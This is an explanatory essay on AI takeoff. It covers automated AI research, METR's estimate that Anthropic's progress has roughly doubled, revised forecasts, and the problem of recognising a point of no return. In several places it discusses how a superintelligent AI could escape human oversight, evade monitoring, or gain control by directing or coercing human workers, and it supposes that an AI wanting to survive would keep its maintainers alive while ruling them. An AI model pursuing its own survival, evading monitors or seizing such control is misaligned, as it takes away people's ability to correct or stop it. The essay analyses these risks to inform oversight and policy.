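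Since then, the AI Futures Project has become more worried about the same step. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. They say companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that using a misaligned one for recursive self-improvement would leave people in an "extremely bad position". They want an industry-wide pause before a SAR exists, which would leave a margin the fictional committee didn't have.

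### The warning of September 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues also tie the loss of options to the start of rapid self-improvement. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026, they write, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Others hold senior posts in the industry, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. The paper came from a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy.

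Their argument starts from figures that AI companies have reported. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (Dong Jing, 2026), a Chinese account of the paper, reports central estimates of *r*, the returns to research, in three areas of AI research. They lie between about 1.2 and 1.9, above the threshold of 1 at which progress accelerates. By the same account, if research were fully automated and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year of today's progress would take about five weeks.

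Chan and colleagues warn that people might have so little oversight of automated research that a superintelligent system escaped their control irreversibly. They also warn that a small lead in AI could become a decisive one, and that even the prospect of this could provoke a war. They don't treat an intelligence explosion as certain. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, they say that limited computing power, diminishing returns, slow training runs and tasks that resist automation might prevent one.

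They write that the window closes when an explosion starts, which need not be when the late stage starts. Part of the danger is speed. If AI progresses ten times as fast as now, a law that takes a year to pass will respond to a situation that is out of date by ten years of progress at today's pace. A government that already had the legal power and the technical means to halt research could act within days, however fast the research was going, so the window is wider for governments that prepare.

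Chan and colleagues mostly ask for preparation of this kind. They want governments to track how far AI has automated research by placing auditors inside the leading companies and requiring regular reports. They want officials to be able to constrain an explosion through a speed limit on capabilities, isolated computers for AI research and the option of shutting down risky experiments. They also ask for international agreements on the pace of progress, with methods of verifying them worked out in advance. Finally, they ask for measures across society, including emergency plans for cyberattacks, lost jobs and AI that people can no longer control.

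Paul Christiano, who had long expected a gradual takeoff, also warned that month that he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). At the time, people still supervised most of the research closely, even at Anthropic.

### After the late stage has begun

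An AI that does all its own research still runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people power and repair. As long as it needs these workers, they might be able to stop it by refusing to work. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that control enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to no longer need human workers.

In their debate in *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when this could happen. Cotra thinks it will probably happen within ten years. Lee sees less than a 10 percent chance that it happens within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

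Cotra and Lee disagree first about robots. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but they aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that poor software is the main reason, in which case better AI would make existing designs far more capable. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when cut, whereas a robot might have to go back to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor. He estimates that getting from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Six years earlier, he had written about delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still aren't widespread.

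Lee also expects people to keep the last 1 percent of many jobs, because it will usually be cheaper to bolt a specialised robot to the floor and pay someone to bring it parts than to build a robot that can do everything. Those tasks are scattered around the world. A factory that needs ore from a mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody at that mine.

Knowledge that nobody has written down is another obstacle. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that more intelligent systems could work out much of the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligence might do without humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.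 Lee doesn't rule this out but suspects such machines would take decades to develop.

Lee's examples are good evidence about how fast human engineers and ordinary businesses fill the world with machines, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, which is much of the reason Cotra's shorter estimate is persuasive. Even on her estimate, the interval between the late stage and self-sufficiency could be long. Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

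People may well have no power during that interval, because AI could gain control through them long before it could do without them. Lee accepts that an AI could in principle run a whole society if people wore cameras and earpieces and did as it told them. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a takeover might need only a few willing helpers, or people the AI could coerce. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions even with an AI directing the work. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time.

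Even tens of millions of workers might not be much of a safeguard. Kings depended on farmers and soldiers who could have brought them down by refusing to work or fight, but mostly didn't. To resist, a miner in Chile would have to know that the ore was helping an AI hold power, and then persuade other miners to stop work while the wages were still good. The AI might act through a company or a government, so the job would look the same as before.

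Some refusals would also work too slowly. If chip-factory workers went on strike, existing chips would keep running for years. Cutting off a data centre's electricity would stop it much sooner, but relatively few people could do that, and anyone protecting the AI would guard the power supply first.

AI's physical dependence on people protects them better from extinction than from loss of control. An AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to kill the people who maintained it, but it could still rule them. The point of no return comes after the start of the late stage only if people keep both the jobs that AI can't do and the ability to act together.

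### Moving the point or only delaying it

The order depends on things people might change, such as how well companies protect their models, whether governments trust one another, and how well anyone can check what an AI is doing. The share of research that AI does doesn't by itself determine it. An agreed slowdown would give people time to make changes, and how they used that time would determine whether the slowdown moved the point of no return relative to the late stage or only postponed it.

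A simple model with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose AI's ability is 60 on some scale, and people can safely oversee AI up to 80. Ability rises by 10 points a year and the oversight limit by 4. People lose control when ability passes that limit.

| What happens | Years until people lose control | AI's ability at that point |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.3 | 93 |
| AI's progress halves | 20 | 160 |
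| AI's progress stops for two years, then resumes at full speed | 6.7 | 107 |
| No slowdown, and oversight never improves | 2 | 80 |
| AI's progress halves, and oversight never improves | 4 | 80 |

If oversight never improves, slower progress only delays the loss of control by two years, and it happens at the same level of AI ability. If oversight keeps improving, the same slowdown lets people safely use far more capable AI, and if AI progressed by less than four points a year, they would never lose control. Even a two-year halt postpones the loss by more than three years, because oversight keeps improving while AI does not.

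The benefit disappears if AI progress continues during the halt. Suppose companies spend the two years finding better training methods, and AI ability jumps by 20 points as soon as the halt ends. People then lose control after 3.3 years, just as they would have without the halt.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project describes a much longer slowdown, which it offers as a recommendation and not a forecast (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In this plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. All AI research becomes public, so governments can see what everyone is doing and enforce safety rules. Dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. The great powers also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each of them destroy the others' computing power if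 the deal failed.

This plan is meant to move the point of no return. Public research leaves less to steal, and if many companies are equally advanced, no small group has sole control of superintelligence. But more organisations would then be able to race if the deal collapsed. A breakdown in 2035 might be harder to contain than the race of 2029, when only a few companies were close to the lead. The plan also needs two rival governments to act about a year before it would be too late, and its creators describe it as succeeding "only in the nick of time".

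AI companies have discussed a less ambitious arrangement. In November 2026 Pachocki suggested that they agree on common limits, and that no company cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. In the model's terms, AI's ability could rise past each limit only after oversight had risen, so a limit that worked would do more than delay the loss of control. A pause with a fixed end date might only delay it, because the pause could end before oversight had improved.

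The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes shared measures and writes that people "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". For him, the danger is the lack of oversight, so automated research that people could still check would be on the safe side of the line.

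Kaplan's main reservation is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. A limit on loss alone could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, as in the example of the 20-point jump.

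Companies could also cheat on a limit on how well models predict text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would be worse at predicting ordinary text, so it might stay within the limit. They still think the proposal would do some good as part of a larger scheme.

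According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Kaplan also compared o3 with GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. He wants companies to track three things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

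## Can the crossing be recognised while it happens?

The last measure on Kaplan's list, how much AI is speeding up AI research, would be the most useful for telling whether a takeoff was moving from its middle stage to its late one, but it is also the hardest to obtain. A company knows how fast its models are improving, but not how fast they would have improved if nobody had used AI to build them. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026 trying to estimate this, and the top of its estimated range was more than twice the bottom.

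### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic had invited them while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), though the companies give it free use of their models.

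METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its main public estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

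That interval is reliable only if METR analysed the scores in the right way. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the figure for all developers could be the misleading one.

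Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks of the kind found in benchmarks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks ability in the wider world.

The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish than its pace. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. It also found that AI without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

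Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable motive for a company worried about a race, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement. Publishing everything would not settle the matter either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

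METR's independence also had limits. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

AI-driven acceleration is how many times faster AI progress runs because of AI's own contribution to research. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9. If AI supplies 80 percent of that increase, it adds 0.72, so the estimated AI-driven acceleration is about 1.7. Treating AI's share as an exponent, 1.9^0.8, also gives about 1.7.

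The result depends much more on the first number, 1.9, than on the method. Using 1.5 or 2.8 instead would give an AI-driven acceleration of 1.4 or 2.4, and using the figure for all developers would give 1.3. The calculation also combines an average over a year with METR's guess at the present share. AI probably contributed less in late 2025 than it did a year later, so 1.7 is a rough figure even if both of METR's numbers are right.

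### The forecast that followed

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project changed their forecast. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance of a SAR before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks before 2028.

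The estimate of 1.7 had surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, it had run its model with each forecaster's assumptions. Even with Kokotajlo's, the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by that much in November 2026. The surprise could mean that either the model or the new estimate was wrong. The group mostly blamed the model and tried several simpler ways of forecasting a SAR.

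| What the forecasters extrapolated | When a SAR would arrive |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| How far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| The productivity gained from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| The full model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

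The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the acceleration, several of the dates are too early. The earliest date also becomes later when the forecasters require the simulations to show an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026 as well as 1.7 in November. In those simulations, AI's help grows more slowly than in most of the ones that match only the November figure.

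Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because the subject was urgent, that the modelling may contain errors, and that they could not establish why their earlier model had failed. Other forecasters changed their forecasts less. Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, three weeks after METR's assessment. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that the difference between 20 and 50 percent matters little for policy, since either figure would justify serious preparation.

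### What staff productivity can show

Companies can count what their staff produce every day, so a sharp change in productivity might give an earlier warning than test scores. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

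In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa estimated how much faster research would go if researchers really produced eight times as much code. He assumed that they had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helped only with coding. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This result barely depends on how well code substitutes for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers with fast coding tools soon have all the code they can use and turn to other tasks. Producing eight times as much code in the little time they still spend on it would take a very large coding speed-up, about 23 times in one of Kwa's cases. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a coding speed-up of about four times is enough. Either way, their total output rises about threefold.

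The assumption about time matters much more. The same formula would give 1.9 if researchers had spent 30 percent of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70 percent. Kwa's estimate also falls to about two if AI uses nearly twice as many lines of code as a person to do the same job, which is roughly what METR saw in a small trial in 2025. Allowing for such problems, he settled on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

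Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. At Anthropic, the typical estimate rose from twice as productive in February 2026 to four times in March, and informal reports later in the year put it at about 12 times. People who use AI most may also be the most likely to answer such surveys.

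Even a perfect measure of productivity would not show how fast AI is progressing. Kwa used a formula of Greenblatt's to calculate that researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks the figure is about 10. Her estimate starts from the two sources of AI progress, better algorithms and more chips. If each contributes equally and the supply of chips grows as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

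She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. On that assumption, improving algorithms two or three times as fast without more computing power takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month, which brings her estimate to about 10 times as much. She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report. The match gives some support to METR's estimate, but under Kwa's formula a 12-fold gain in labour would produce a nearly fourfold acceleration.

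OpenAI's figures measure how much AI its researchers use. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes a company chart on which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, explains that these amounts are what outside customers would pay, not what the agents cost OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

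Those sums show that researchers have changed how they work, but they are a poor measure of progress. Another year of monthly doubling would take the median researcher from $600 to about $2.5 million a day, so the trend must soon slow even if research keeps accelerating. Willison suspects that the steep rise in late summer began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, the jump was caused by a new product rather than a gradual change in the research.

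The agents' abilities were uneven too. They completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. OpenAI warned in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as the company's measures of AI use, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### A threshold that insiders could not place

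Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company crosses it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "well short of" such a doubling. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. The report relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a "no", and did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

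In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw a private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* as less certain. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

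In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. That same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company had already crossed it. These judgements placed the crossing in the near future, in the recent past, or possibly nearly four months earlier.

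This can happen without anyone being dishonest. METR's interval for the acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the threshold of 2 is well within it, so the index could not show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. Anthropic had access to more evidence than anyone else, yet its own private report still contained evidence for both conclusions.

The wording also leaves room for disagreement. If AI alone has to double the pace, an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 is not enough. If the total has to double and AI only has to be a plausible cause, 1.9 is enough only if it is rounded up to 2. The baseline is also uncertain. METR compared the past year with a period that ran to October 2025, when Anthropic's staff were already using AI to write code. If AI was speeding up research during that period, the pace without AI was slower than METR's baseline, and the true acceleration is larger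 than 1.9.

A company could decide in advance what to do when it can't tell whether a crossing is happening. If it waits until a crossing is clear, it will act late whenever the evidence is poor. It could instead act as soon as a crossing is plausible, a standard that the sentence in Anthropic's private August report would have met, though it would then sometimes act unnecessarily. Acting early is better when delay could be harmful and the response is mild, such as closer monitoring or an outside review, but it is harder to justify when the response is to stop work.

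### Why a change of pace shows late

Suppose a capability index has been rising by 15 points a year, and the pace suddenly increases to 29, or 1.9 times as fast. The gap between the index and its old trend would grow gradually, reaching 14 points after a year.

| Time since the change | Rise at the old pace | Rise at the new pace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 | 7.25 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 14.5 | 7 |
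| 9 months | 11.25 | 21.75 | 10.5 |
| 12 months | 15 | 29 | 14 |

A gap of 3.5 points from the trend is easy to miss, because individual models score above or below it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 came out within two months of each other in 2025, and their scores differed by 12 points. After a year, a gap of 14 points across several models is hard to explain as luck. But by then the models have already reached the level that the old trend predicted for almost a year later.

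The writer Benjamin Todd faced this problem in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to represent about six months of progress in two. On a trend of 15 points a year, that is a gain of 7.5 points instead of the expected 2.5, which put a single model about five points above the trend. At a pace of 29 points a year, progress would take more than four months to get that far above the 15-point trend.

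Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large training run, which would bring later progress forward without changing the trend. He considered whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the productivity figures seemed too small. Greenblatt estimated that researchers were 1.6 times as productive, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell, although the acceleration was already about six months old if METR has dated it correctly.

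His caution was reasonable on the evidence he had, and outsiders had less evidence than Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and the same pace of progress before and after it. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of models that Anthropic had not released are included. METR dated each of those models to when most employees could use it. Outsiders who wait for a model's release may learn about it after it has already helped to build the next one.

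Better statistics can help somewhat. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry explains that Epoch AI's new method for calculating its index gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and lets people compare models directly. This makes it easier to judge whether one model is really ahead of another, but distinguishing a lucky release from a new trend still requires later models.

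A much larger acceleration would stand out from the noise sooner, but the time between models would then limit how early it could be detected. At ten times the old pace, the index would rise by 150 points a year. If a company tested a new model every two months, each would score 25 points above the last, a gain that would have taken 20 months at the old pace. By the time of the first clear reading, there might be little time left to respond.

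METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already score close to the maximum. An index built on saturated tests can level off while ability keeps rising, hiding an acceleration. When Todd wrote, the longest task in METR's own test would have taken a person about 30 hours. He estimated that Mythos could complete 40-hour tasks half the time, which the test could not measure. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, likewise warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow. The tests are therefore likely to be least reliable as a takeoff approaches its late stage.

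### Looking for a takeoff in the economy

Economic statistics come from outside the AI companies, so no company can redact them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 American indicators that should rise if AI causes explosive growth. They include output and productivity growth, real interest rates, the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, the share of investment that goes to computers and software, and energy use. Three of the 12 come from a list Nordhaus proposed in 2021.

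For each indicator, the Stanford researchers fit a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. They then simulate many histories in which the trend went flat in 2010. A real figure higher than 95 percent of the simulated ones counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, one higher than 80 percent counts as mild evidence, and one in the lowest 20 percent counts as evidence against a takeoff.

In a recent reading, two indicators gave strong evidence of a takeoff, three gave mild evidence and seven were neutral. The researchers saw no decisive evidence. Growth in output and productivity, the most direct signs, had stayed at recent levels.

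Even the two strong results, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of business assets, are weaker evidence than they seem. Both measures were rising long before modern AI and have continued to rise. The simulations hold the trend flat after 2010, so an indicator that only continues its earlier rise can score as strong evidence. If nothing had changed since 2010, about one in five indicators, or two to three of the 12, would still reach the mild or strong range by chance.

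The tracker could also remain neutral through an intelligence explosion, since the wider economy may lag far behind the AI companies. Interest rates are the main exception because they depend partly on what people expect. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, so interest rates have to rise to attract savings. Real rates were high but not outside their usual range, which suggests that investors as a group did not expect explosive growth soon, though they may have been as surprised as the forecasters were.

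Todd suggests watching the price of renting AI chips, which can change within weeks. If AI could do a skilled worker's job, companies would pay far more for the chips to run it. Rents had usually fallen by about 30 percent a year, but they rose by 30 percent in the four months before he wrote. The rise might be an early sign of a takeoff, or it might only reflect the popularity of a few new coding products. Rental prices are available sooner than growth figures, but they are just as hard to interpret.

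### Which boundaries anyone could observe

The proposed boundaries differ greatly in when, and whether, anyone could know that AI had crossed them.

| Boundary | When anyone could know | What the knowledge would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace a company's coders | As it happens, inside the company | Measurements of how much AI speeds up coding |
| AI does most of the research (the crossover) | As it happens, inside the company | Records of who does each task |
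| AI doubles the pace of progress | Months later | Scores from several models, and a judgement about the cause |
| Research parity | Only by estimate | A guess at what people or AI would achieve alone |
| Self-improvement sustains itself | Afterwards, and never with certainty | Progress that keeps speeding up without more chips or staff |
| Fast growth in world output | Afterwards | One to four years of economic statistics |
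| Research adequacy | Probably never to the day | A research effort with no people in it |
| The event horizon or point of no return | Never directly | What would have happened if people had acted differently |

The crossover is the most useful of these for recognising the late stage, because people can track it without waiting for a trend to emerge. A company can sort its research tasks by how much of the work AI did and update the figures every month. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing such a measure regularly and plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor it.

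AI's share of the work still depends partly on how it is defined. An AI might complete 95 percent of a company's tasks while a few people chose every experiment that mattered. Counting tasks would then put the company in the late stage, but weighting them by importance might not. Two companies could also sort the same work differently, so outsiders would need to see the sorting rules as well as the results. But these disagreements are about existing records, which an auditor can examine.

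Adequacy leaves no such record because, as Cotra pointed out, no company would hand over its research that early. A company that reached parity would know it had already passed adequacy, but not whether it had done so two months or two years earlier. This uncertainty does little harm, since an AI that can barely do research alone makes little difference to the pace of research while people are still working.

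The point of no return is harder to observe for a different reason. People who have passed it might see nothing unusual, just as someone inside a black hole's horizon can't detect having crossed it. To confirm that they had passed it, they would have to know that every realistic effort to change course from then on would fail, and they can try only some of them. A successful effort would prove that they had not passed it, but a failed one would not fully confirm that they had, because a better attempt might have worked.

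However, people can check some of the things their influence depends on. The theft of a model happens on a particular date, even if the company learns of it later. A government can find out whether it has the legal power to close a data centre, and a company can practise shutting down its agents. Anthropic also proposes to report how well it can oversee and intervene in what its agents do on its own systems. A good result would show that people could still stop those agents, but not that they could stop a rival's, or that anyone with the authority to stop them would act in time.
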